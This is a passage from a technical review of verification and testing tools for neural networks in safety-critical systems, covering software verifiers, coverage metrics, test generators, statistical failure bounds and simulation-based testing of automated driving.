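One remedy is to verify the program that will run in the product. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC read C code and model the rounding of each operation. They can find the SoftSign error, for example, because they treat the function's inputs as 32-bit numbers. The engineer writes the property into the program as an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches that line.

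Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each program because they had designed the program to have it or had tried every input. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. About one in five of their verdicts was wrong, which is too many for safety evidence.

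The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, so the team supplied the code for functions such as tanh, but this made little difference.

Software verifiers improve when their developers have suitable test problems. Most of the tools became much better at neural-network code between 2023 and 2024, after the team published an earlier version of the benchmark. The new version has had a smaller effect so far, but it has been part of the main competition for software verifiers since 2026, so developers now have a reason to work on neural-network code. For now, a software verifier is most useful for checking a single activation function or layer, where an exhaustive test can often confirm its verdict.

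### CERN's cooling-tower controller

A trial at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, compared the two approaches on one controller. Cooling towers for the Large Hadron Collider must keep water within a narrow temperature range while using little energy. A conventional controller can calculate the best settings, but this takes more memory and computing power than the industrial computers on site can easily provide, so CERN's engineers trained a small neural network to imitate the conventional one. The network takes three temperatures as input, has four hidden layers of eight neurons, and selects a fan speed and one of three operating modes. In "ventilation" mode, the fan blows air through the water.

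In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a preliminary version of this network with three tools: PLCverif, which uses CBMC to analyse the code that runs on the industrial computer; Z3, a general constraint solver; and nnenum, a neural-network verifier. The table gives their running times in seconds. A dash means that the team could not check the property with that tool.

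| Question | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller select a given mode? (average of three) | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 |
| Can the fan speed reach a given range? (average of four) | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 |
| Does the fan run at 60% to 100% in ventilation mode? | 2,469 | 1,049 | – |
| Does ventilation mode continue when all temperatures rise? | 144 | 727 | under 1 |
| Can the softmax calculation overflow? | 11 | – | – |
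| Can a slight change in temperature change the mode? | 3,517 | 2,820 | – |

nnenum was thousands of times faster, but the team had to change the network before it could use the tool. They converted the weights from the controller's code by hand, removed the softmax, and split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output. After the split, they could no longer check a property that involves both the mode and the fan speed. They also tried α,β-CROWN and another neural-network verifier, VeriNet, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

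Checking for overflow is the clearest example of why someone might accept PLCverif's long running times. Softmax outputs are always positive in exact arithmetic, so a negative output can only come from a number too large for its type, which cannot happen in an idealised network. PLCverif completed the check in 11 seconds and found no overflow.

The tools found counterexamples to every other property, but many were harmless. For example, a counterexample to the claim that the controller never selects a mode only shows that it can select that mode, which is what the engineers wanted. But the fan-speed violation was a real fault. When the team entered the three temperatures into a simulator of the industrial computer, the network selected ventilation with a fan speed outside the permitted range.

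The simulator check was also valuable because it confirmed the fault without relying on the fan-speed assertion. As printed in the paper, that assertion lacks the "not" that the similar assertions have, so normal operation would violate it, though this may only be a misprint.

The team also tried every possible input. The temperatures have one decimal place and limited ranges, which leaves 273,921 combinations. Testing them all took 288 seconds and covered all the properties at once, whereas PLCverif needed almost 13 hours in total. Exhaustive testing was therefore the better method for this controller, but a fourth sensor with 100 possible values would raise the testing time to about eight hours, and a fifth to more than a month.

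Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend verifying as much as possible with PLCverif, switching to a neural-network verifier when PLCverif becomes too slow, and checking the results in a simulator.

### Quantised networks

Another remedy is to make rounding matter less by quantising the network, which means storing its weights as small whole numbers. Whole-number addition is exact as long as the result fits into the available bits, so the order of additions makes no difference. With 32-bit whole numbers, 100000000 + 1 − 100000000 is 1 in either order.

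The engineer has to verify the quantised version itself, as with any altered network. The verifier also needs rules for the operations that turn large sums back into small whole numbers. The graph of these operations is a staircase rather than a smooth curve or a few straight pieces, and many tools that handle ReLU have no rule for them.

VNN-COMP includes an extreme case, three traffic-sign classifiers in which almost every weight is −1 or 1. The classifier with only such weights recognises 81.5% of German signs, while the other two, which keep a few ordinary numbers, recognise 95.3% and 96.5%. Part of that gap may be due to picture size, as the first classifier receives the smallest pictures. The ordinary numbers also reintroduce rounding errors. These networks reduce intermediate results to −1 or 1 according to their sign, so a tiny rounding error near zero can flip a value from one to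 the other.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers can guard against their own bugs by producing a proof for a small, separate program to check. The checker does not have to search for the proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and easier to get right.

For the absolute-value network and the property that y is at most 1.5, the proof could record the split at x = 0 and the upper limit of 1 on y in each half. A counterexample needs y above 1.5, which contradicts that limit. The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs and that each calculation ends in a contradiction. For a larger ReLU network, the proof lists many such cases, each with the inequalities to add up and the number to multiply each inequality by before adding. The checker only has to do the arithmetic, regardless of how the verifier found those numbers.

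Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Researchers have written a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which lets them prove properties of the checker itself. Imandra can calculate with exact fractions, so rounding cannot make an invalid proof look valid. Calculating with exact fractions is slower than with floating-point numbers, and a proof with millions of cases takes a long time to write, store and check.

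A checker also has to determine independently what the network computes. If it used auto_LiRPA's old interpretation of average pooling, it would accept the same false proofs as the verifier.

Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier, so it does not help with others. More tools are beginning to produce proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, and a 2025 method for verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. With that method, the proof must also show that the replacement is valid. The competition did not require proofs in 2026, but its organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

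Even a checked proof normally applies to the network in exact arithmetic, without the rounding that occurs when the product runs it. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit than the product needs, as for a replacement network, but then has to justify the size of that margin for the product's processor and libraries.

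## Test generation and coverage tools

When a network is too large to verify, or nobody can write the requirement as a formula, engineers have to rely on testing. The simplest tools test the network by itself, without a simulator. They choose or alter an input, run the network on it, judge the output and measure how thorough the tests have been, and every step except running the network is difficult.

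### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017 as an alternative to code coverage, because a single input usually runs all of a network's code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. The table shows the outputs of four neurons in two tests.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
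| Test A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Test B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, test A covers neurons 1 and 4, and test B covers neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 75%. The same two tests reach 100% with a threshold of 0.05 but only 25% with a threshold of 0.5, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

DeepXplore also generates tests that raise coverage. Pei, Wang and colleagues explain in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that the tool picks a neuron and calculates which change to the input would increase that neuron's output most. This change might brighten some pixels and darken others in a way that no camera would, so DeepXplore adjusts it to match a realistic effect. For example, it changes every pixel by the same amount to imitate brighter light.

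How far a generator can raise coverage depends on the network and the data. MNIST's 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. In malware detection, the complete test set covered 100%, so neuron coverage could not guide further testing there, even if faults remained.

Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a simple fault. The absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), breaks the requirement that y is at most 0.8 whenever x is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Two tests, x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, together activate both neurons above a threshold of 0.25, so coverage is 100%, yet both tests pass.

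### Finer measures

DeepGauge, a set of coverage measures from 2018, requires more than one activation per neuron. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), DeepGauge records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into k sections and checks which sections the tests reach. It also checks whether any test produces an output beyond that range.

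In the absolute-value network, both neurons range from 0 to 1. With ten sections each, full coverage requires a test with x at 0.9 or above, which would expose the fault. But the measure treats each neuron separately, so tests with full coverage can easily miss a fault that depends on several neurons at once. For example, two neurons with ten sections each have 100 combinations of sections, but ten tests can cover all 20 sections while trying only ten combinations.

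Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those of the training data. It sorts tests into bins by how unusual they are and counts the bins that contain at least one test.

A newer measure, NLC, uses no thresholds or sections. It adds up how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes NLC unreliable as a coverage measure, because additional tests can lower it. For example, if two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

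Adding a test can lower NLC's value, so its developers chose to ignore any test that does. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, but if they come last, it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times for each of three networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no upper limit, so it doesn't show when to stop testing.

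### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

A coverage figure would be useful safety evidence if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) checked this by measuring the Spearman rank correlation between the coverage of subsets of test inputs and the number of faults each subset revealed. The coverage measures included neuron coverage, four DeepGauge measures and two kinds of surprise coverage. One kind of surprise coverage had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any data set or network, and the paper concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

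The 2019 study that describes DeepGauge also found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural inputs and could coincide with worse fault detection.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more "critical pathways" failed more often in all the networks it examined. The method identifies these pathways by linking neuron activations to test failures. An engineer who already has some failures can therefore use it to find more, but the result doesn't show how to judge whether a test set with no failures is thorough.

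Coverage-guided generators may still find faults that other methods miss. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that these generators are less effective than attacks that use the network's gradients to find damaging changes to its inputs. But retraining the network with such attacks did not fix the defects that the coverage-guided tests had found. A team with enough time could therefore benefit from running both.

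The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. Most studies count adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, deliberately harmful changes. Developers also care about ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong and about mistakes in the training code. Kim and colleagues note that nobody has assembled a comprehensive benchmark of real faults, so they used 101 "mutants", networks into which a tool had inserted typical developer mistakes. An ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered pictures exposed 46. NLC's developers had assumed the altered set was weaker because the alterations did not change the original network's predictions. The difference is small, but it contradicts the ranking that had made NLC look better than its rivals.

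Many developers never measured whether their tools detected faults or improved the network. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues. In 21 of them, the proposed method did not improve the network's accuracy, its robustness or its performance on new kinds of data. Nineteen of those 21 methods generated new inputs, which their developers judged only by how much the inputs raised coverage. Because coverage is only weakly linked to faults, higher coverage alone is a poor reason to choose a tool.

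### The test-oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Newly generated pictures have no labels, unlike those in a standard data set, which people have already labelled. Without a label or some other test oracle, the tool cannot check whether the network's answer is right. Paying people to label all the new pictures would remove most of the benefit of generating them automatically.

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. If only one answer can be correct, at least one network must be wrong. The method misses errors that all the networks share, and a person still has to find out which network is at fault. It also requires several networks, and a product team may have only one.

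Metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs for two inputs, so a tool can apply it without knowing the correct output for either. For example, suppose a cruise controller receives a car's speed and its distance to the car in front. If the distance shrinks and the speed stays the same, the acceleration should not rise. This is a monotonicity property, but each test checks it for only one pair of inputs.

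DeepTest, also from 2018, applies the idea to networks that steer a car. It adds effects such as rain, fog and blur to pictures of roads, and combines those that raise neuron coverage. The steering angle should stay about the same. Requiring exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, because a car can take a bend safely with slightly different angles. DeepTest therefore accepts an altered picture if

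(h − t)² ≤ λ × MSE

where h is the human driver's angle for the original picture, t is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ. A larger value causes fewer false alarms but misses more real errors.

With λ = 4 and an MSE of 4 square degrees, the network can be up to 4 degrees off and still pass. A less accurate network with an MSE of 9 can be up to 6 degrees off, so it can pass a test that the better network fails. A team that compares two networks should use the same fixed tolerance for both.

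A metamorphic relation is invalid when the change to the input alters the correct answer. Pei and colleagues give the example of requiring an image's classification to stay the same under any rotation, even though a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign. If a tool shifts a road picture sideways, the car appears to have moved within its lane and should steer back. A test that expects the steering to stay the same would then fail a network that steers back and pass one that ignores the shift.

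The tester can limit the change, for example to rotations of at most five degrees, or specify how the answer should change. If the road image is mirrored, for instance, the steering angle should be equal and opposite. Both solutions require someone who knows the application. Fog is harder to handle because the car should slow down when the fog is dense enough, and a relation about steering alone does not cover speed.

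### Invalid inputs and changed labels

Generators that alter pictures usually assume that the original label still applies. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this assumption with 220 human assessors. They used five generators to turn pictures of the digit 5 or of pizza into pictures that a network misclassified. Two assessors looked at each result and either named what it showed or rejected it as invalid.

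DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, which produce new pictures similar to their training data. DeepJanus changes a digit's outline. The table gives the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), excluding pictures on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid pictures that kept their label | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid pictures that kept their label |
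|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad's house-number images looked convincing, but most no longer showed a 5. The tool counted them as failures even though the network may have classified the new digit correctly. Only about 8% of its reported failures on this set were both valid and correctly labelled. The exact percentages may not hold for other classes, since each generator produced only 100 images per digit set, all from a single class. But an engineer should have people check a sample of the failures before submitting a raw count or retraining a network on them.

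Automatic checks can do only part of this work. Riccio and Tonella tried two that learn to reconstruct the training pictures and reject any new picture they reconstruct badly. The checks agreed with the assessors 78% of the time. On ImageNet, both accepted every generated picture, including some from Sinvad that people described as showing no real object. They also cannot detect when a valid picture of a 5 has turned into a valid picture of a 1.

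Larger images make the problem worse. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran four tools on three networks of increasing complexity. The table shows the share of original images for which each tool produced at least one misclassified version, and the time it took per image.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per picture, MNIST | Time per picture, ImageNet |
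|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% | 2 seconds | 18 minutes |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 16 seconds | 1 minute |
| SinVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100% | 58 seconds | 9 minutes |

SinVAD (Sinvad in the earlier study) has a perfect score on ImageNet because it produced invalid pictures, some of them just black. DeepFault was the worst tool on MNIST and the best on CIFAR-10, so a trial on one data set can be badly misleading. These rates may also include pictures whose true label changed, because Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness with an automatic similarity score and did not ask people to label the pictures.

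### Choosing which inputs to label

A deployed system can record far more inputs than people can label. Test-selection tools rank these inputs so that people label the most revealing ones first. DeepGini does this with the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its classes. Its score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

DeepGini gives an input a score of 0.5 when the network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. It ranks the inputs with the highest scores first, since the network is least certain about them.

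Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, checked the original claims for DeepGini on eight test sets. Chance differences in training can affect such comparisons, so they repeated the experiments on 100 separately trained networks and trained 32,200 models in all. DeepGini beat neuron coverage and surprise coverage, and it was faster. But ranking inputs by the probability of the predicted class, which takes a few lines of code and no special tool, worked as well as DeepGini.

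Any ranking by uncertainty puts confident mistakes at the bottom. If a network is 99% sure that a pedestrian is a shadow, the team may never look at the image. The team should therefore also label some randomly chosen inputs.

### Whether the tools still run

Most of these generators are research prototypes that need work before they run on a new network. Mzoughi and colleagues found that many were designed for simpler networks and older data sets. They had to change how DeepHunter records neuron activity before it worked on EfficientNet, the most modern of their three networks. Switching to a new data set meant editing many code files. They could not adapt SinVAD to ImageNet's larger images, although Riccio and Tonella had run it on ImageNet in 2022 by replacing its image generator with a much stronger one.

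Tools that depend on one framework create further work. Riccio and Tonella compared five generators, three that used TensorFlow and two that used PyTorch. No single network file worked with all five, so they rebuilt each network in PyTorch and copied the weights. None of the tools originally supported all three image datasets in the study, and the researchers found no way to apply DeepJanus to ImageNet because DeepJanus needs a simple model of what each image shows.

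Surprise coverage can be hard to compute. Weiss and Tonella calculate that one version, with settings meant to speed it up, could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory for MNIST, a dataset of small images. Another version relied on a statistical routine that could crash when given too many neurons. They rewrote both and released the code as packages that install with one command, so these measures are much easier to try than most of the generators.

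Outsiders often cannot repeat a published result because the code is missing. Liu (2020), in *On the Replicability and Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Software Engineering*, found that more than 74.2% of 93 studies applying deep learning to software-engineering tasks did not share their source code and data. The figure for testing tools may differ.

Most test generators target image classifiers, so engineers in industrial control have fewer to choose from. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one exception, FalsifyAI, whose coverage measures suit controllers that process a continuous stream of signals.

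### How many passed tests are enough

Statistics offers a way to interpret passed tests that doesn't depend on coverage. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. The chance that it passes N independent tests drawn from those inputs is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If this chance is below 5%, a run without failures would be surprising, so the tester can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The limit is where (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pN), and since ln 0.05 is about −3, this gives

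p ≈ 3/N

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in a million, it needs about three million. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/N, so 3,000 tests with one failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

Even a low failure rate can mean frequent errors. A network that processes ten pictures a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 36 errors in that time. The rest of the system may be able to correct many of them, but the 3/N bound doesn't show whether it can.

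The bound also requires tests that are independent and representative of real use. Three thousand consecutive frames from a camera that records 30 per second cover only 100 seconds of driving, often on one road in one kind of weather, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Inputs produced by a generator that searches for failures or unusual activations do not meet the requirement either, nor do inputs selected by DeepGini. Such tests are good for finding faults, but the share that fails does not estimate the failure rate in use.

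Ashmore and colleagues require a team to produce the verification data independently of the training data. If engineers retrain the network on the failures and rerun the same 3,000 tests, a clean result no longer supports the bound, because the network was trained on some of those tests. The engineers need a new set of labelled inputs each time they want to claim the bound.

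## Simulation-based testing tools

Engineers run a steering network together with a simulated vehicle to see how the network's errors affect the car's path. A test on a single image can show that the steering is two degrees off, but not where the car ends up. The network may correct the error a moment later on a straight road, but on a bend the car may drift towards the edge, where the camera records a view that was not in the training data.

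Road tests alone are not enough to verify automated driving systems. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended simulated system tests in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), after workshops with Swedish automotive experts. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) counted 181 simulators in the literature on driver assistance and automated driving.

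### The test loop

Most of these tools treat testing as a search for bad outcomes and repeat four steps:

1. A generator proposes a scenario as a short list of numbers.
2. The simulator builds the scene and produces sensor data. The system under test responds with commands, the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly, and this exchange repeats many times a second until the run ends.
3. A monitor calculates a score and a pass or fail verdict from the recorded run.
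4. A search algorithm keeps the scenarios with the worst scores and combines or alters them to produce the next ones.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency-braking scenario with three parameters: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. A test fails if the car comes within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

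Suppose two scenarios leave gaps of six and two metres. Both pass, but the second has a score closer to failure, so the search keeps it. If the pedestrian then starts a little later, the gap may shrink to 0.7 metres, which is a failure. With only pass/fail results, the search could not rank the two original scenarios.

The loop is slow because every test simulates a complete drive. In the same trials, a braking test in the detailed simulator CARLA took about 30 seconds. A motorway test in another simulator, BeamNG, took more than five minutes, so a six-hour search ran only 70 tests on average.

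### What ties a generator to its first application

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a typical test generator for lane keeping. It represents a road as a series of segments, each with an angle and a length, and draws a smooth curve through them. It makes new roads by swapping the ends of two existing roads or changing one angle by a few degrees. If a new road crosses itself or leaves the map, the generator replaces it with a random one. The score is the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, and a test fails if this exceeds 2.2 metres.

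Almost all of this depends on lane keeping. The table compares lane keeping with what a team would have to write for an obstacle-avoiding drone or a self-driving train.

| Part of the tool | Lane keeping | Drone | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Angles and lengths of road segments | Positions and sizes of obstacles, wind, planned route | Gradients, curves, signals, objects on the track |
| Validity check | The road stays on the map and does not cross itself | A safe route exists | The signals and route obey the railway's rules |
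| Sensor model | Forward camera near the ground | Camera or depth sensor that tilts with the drone | Sensors that look far enough ahead for a long braking distance |
| Commands | Steering and throttle | Thrust and rotation, or the next point to fly to | Traction and brakes |
| Failure measure | Distance from the lane centre | Distance to the nearest obstacle | Excess speed, or distance travelled past a stop signal |

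The search algorithm can be reused, since it only requires numbers to change and a score to compare, but the lane-keeping score is not useful for trains. Rails hold a train in place, so its distance from the centre of the track is practically always zero. A generator that kept this score would run without an error, but every scenario would score about the same and the search would be no better than random sampling.

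Operations on road segments would not apply to every scenario, because some scenarios don't describe a place. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) test software from the manufacturer Orona that assigns lifts to waiting passengers. One test is a full day of passenger traffic with thousands of arrivals.

Sensor models can cause problems even when the application stays the same. For their lane-keeping study, Sorokin and colleagues started with TCP, a driving network that its developers had trained in CARLA. It failed consistently in the three simulators they wanted to use, so they retrained it on images from all three. This made the comparison possible, but a product team that retrained its network to suit a simulator would no longer be testing the product. The researchers also needed two computers, because BeamNG did not support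 Linux and the Udacity simulator would not run on their Windows machine.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Running the same test twice can give different verdicts. Valle and colleagues list the usual causes, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which parallel tasks finish, delays in messages between programs, and variation in how long a network takes to respond. If a steering command arrives slightly late, the car is in a slightly different place when the next picture is taken, and such differences can grow over a long drive.

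Estimates of how often this happens vary enormously:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests gave inconsistent verdicts, depending on the definition of a failure.
- Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found inconsistent verdicts for up to 74% of tests in some configurations, according to Valle and colleagues.
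- Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found that about a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially affected, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

These studies used different systems, simulators and scenarios, so engineers cannot reuse a rate from any of them and have to measure it on their own setup.

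Repeating a scenario is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of time. If a scenario fails in one run out of ten, a team needs 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA, so 29 runs would take more than six hours.

The 2022 study discarded its inconsistent tests. This gives a cleaner data set but is risky in safety work, because a system close to its limits may really fail in some runs and not others. Inconsistent results can also come from outside the simulator. Orona's lift simulator is deterministic, but the dispatching algorithm makes random choices, so repeated runs still differ.

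Valle and colleagues try to make such failures easier to reproduce. Their tools remove part of a failing test, run the shortened test several times, and check statistically whether the same kind of failure still occurs. They applied the tools to the lifts and to a small wheeled robot controlled by a neural network. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because a shorter run leaves less time for unrelated variations to build up.

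### The same tests in two simulators

A failure that recurs in every run may still come from the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The network left the lane in BeamNG and Donkey but stayed inside it in Udacity.

They then measured how common this is, using three lane-keeping networks. They searched for failures in one simulator, then reran a sample of them five times in each of the other two simulators. A failure counted as confirmed only if it occurred every time. On average, 47% were confirmed, so more than half of the reported failures may have been artifacts of one simulator.

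MultiSim runs each scenario in two simulators during the search and favours scenarios on which both agree. A third simulator confirmed 70% of the failures it found. For an earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, the figure was 65%. Part of MultiSim's gain over a single simulator comes from the design of the comparison, since its failures have already occurred in two simulators before the third checks them. Agreement among three simulators is weaker evidence if they share a simplification, such as a road surface that is never wet.

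In the SimFusion trials, Sorokin and colleagues compared fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones. The simple ones tell the driving software exactly where the obstacles are, or leave out realistic physics. The team ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

These figures look better than they are, because most scenarios are harmless and two simulators can easily agree on those. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper's text describes the disagreements as mostly failures that the simple simulators missed, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common. Either way, the simple simulators were poor at identifying the dangerous cases. In a scenario where another car cuts in, searches in the simple simulator ran about 610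 tests each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

SimFusion uses a fast, simple simulator only where it is likely to be right, and a slow, detailed one elsewhere. A classifier trained on scenarios run in both simulators predicts, from a scenario's numerical values alone, whether their verdicts will agree. If it predicts agreement with high confidence, the tool runs the fast simulator. Otherwise it runs the slow one. With the same time budget, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone.

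But when the team reran a sample of the fast simulator's passed tests in the detailed simulator, 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. SimFusion is a good way to find faults, but its passed tests are therefore weak evidence of safety. The paired runs for Autoware Mini also took 7.4 hours, and a team that changes the vehicle, sensors or network would probably need to collect new ones.

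### Simulated and physical tests

Two simulators can give the same result and both be wrong about the real world. Engineers miss real failures when simulated conditions are easier than real ones, and they investigate problems that do not exist when the simulator has unrealistic faults.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured both effects with a small car on indoor tracks and a simulation of the car and tracks. They tested a neural network that steers from camera images and a driving system that uses a depth sensor and conventional planning software.

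Two of the test setups combined simulation with a physical car. In the first, the real car moves around the room but receives only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the car receives its own sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and scenario | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Physical test |
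|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the same network, the simulator produced five failures on the bend that never happened on the real track, and none in the unfamiliar room, where the real car failed every time. The team had trained the network on real pictures from the first room, so the simulated pictures may have been different enough to cause errors there. The simulation of the second room probably left out the background details that caused the real car to fail. No run failed in any of the four setups when the team placed the obstacles on straight parts of the first track, so testing only easy cases would have made the simulator look accurate.

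To find out why the depth-sensor system failed, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The failures therefore came from how the system perceived the obstacles, and the simulated sensor data was too clean to reveal the problem.

The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% smaller on left turns and 14% smaller on right turns. The team suspects that the simulation was calibrated mainly on right turns.

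Mixed reality matched the physical verdicts in every row, but there were too few runs to show more than rough agreement. The physical tests failed in four of eight attempts at the same scenario, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Because the physical results varied between attempts, a simulator that always gave the same verdict would not have been more realistic. Mixed reality needs a real car, a room and a precise tracking system, so it cannot run thousands of scenarios overnight. It is most useful for obstacles that would be dangerous or expensive to hit.

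Few projects collect enough data to trace a wrong verdict to its cause. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review of the reality gap, 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Most of the studies tried to make simulation more realistic, but more realistic images do not by themselves show that the verdicts are right.

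### How competitions compare the tools

Since 2021, researchers have compared tools for testing self-driving cars in competitions held with software-testing conferences. Early editions compared tools that generate test roads. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the first self-driving track at the ICST conference. In that track, the tools received roads that earlier generators had produced and had to pick, without running a simulation, those on which the car would fail.

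The organisers used 36 test suites from the *SensoDat* (2024) data set, with 32,580 tests in total. Each tool could learn from 80% of a suite and had to choose tests from the remaining 20%. A baseline picked each test with a probability of one half. The table gives averages per suite.

| Tool | Tests selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 |
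| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 73 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 |
| Random choice | 88 | 38% | 156 |

ITS4SDC was the clear winner, but the competition's measures favor cautious tools and don't count missed failures. DRVN Tool comes second in both of the last two columns, but 74% of 14 tests is only about ten failures per suite, compared with about 33 for the random baseline and about 55 for ITS4SDC. DRVN Tool might suit a team that wants a few quick failures after each software change, but a team that wants to find as many faults as possible would do better with random selection than with DRVN Tool.

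The ranking also depends on the stored verdicts, so a tool earned credit for predicting failures that occurred only because of a quirk in the simulator.

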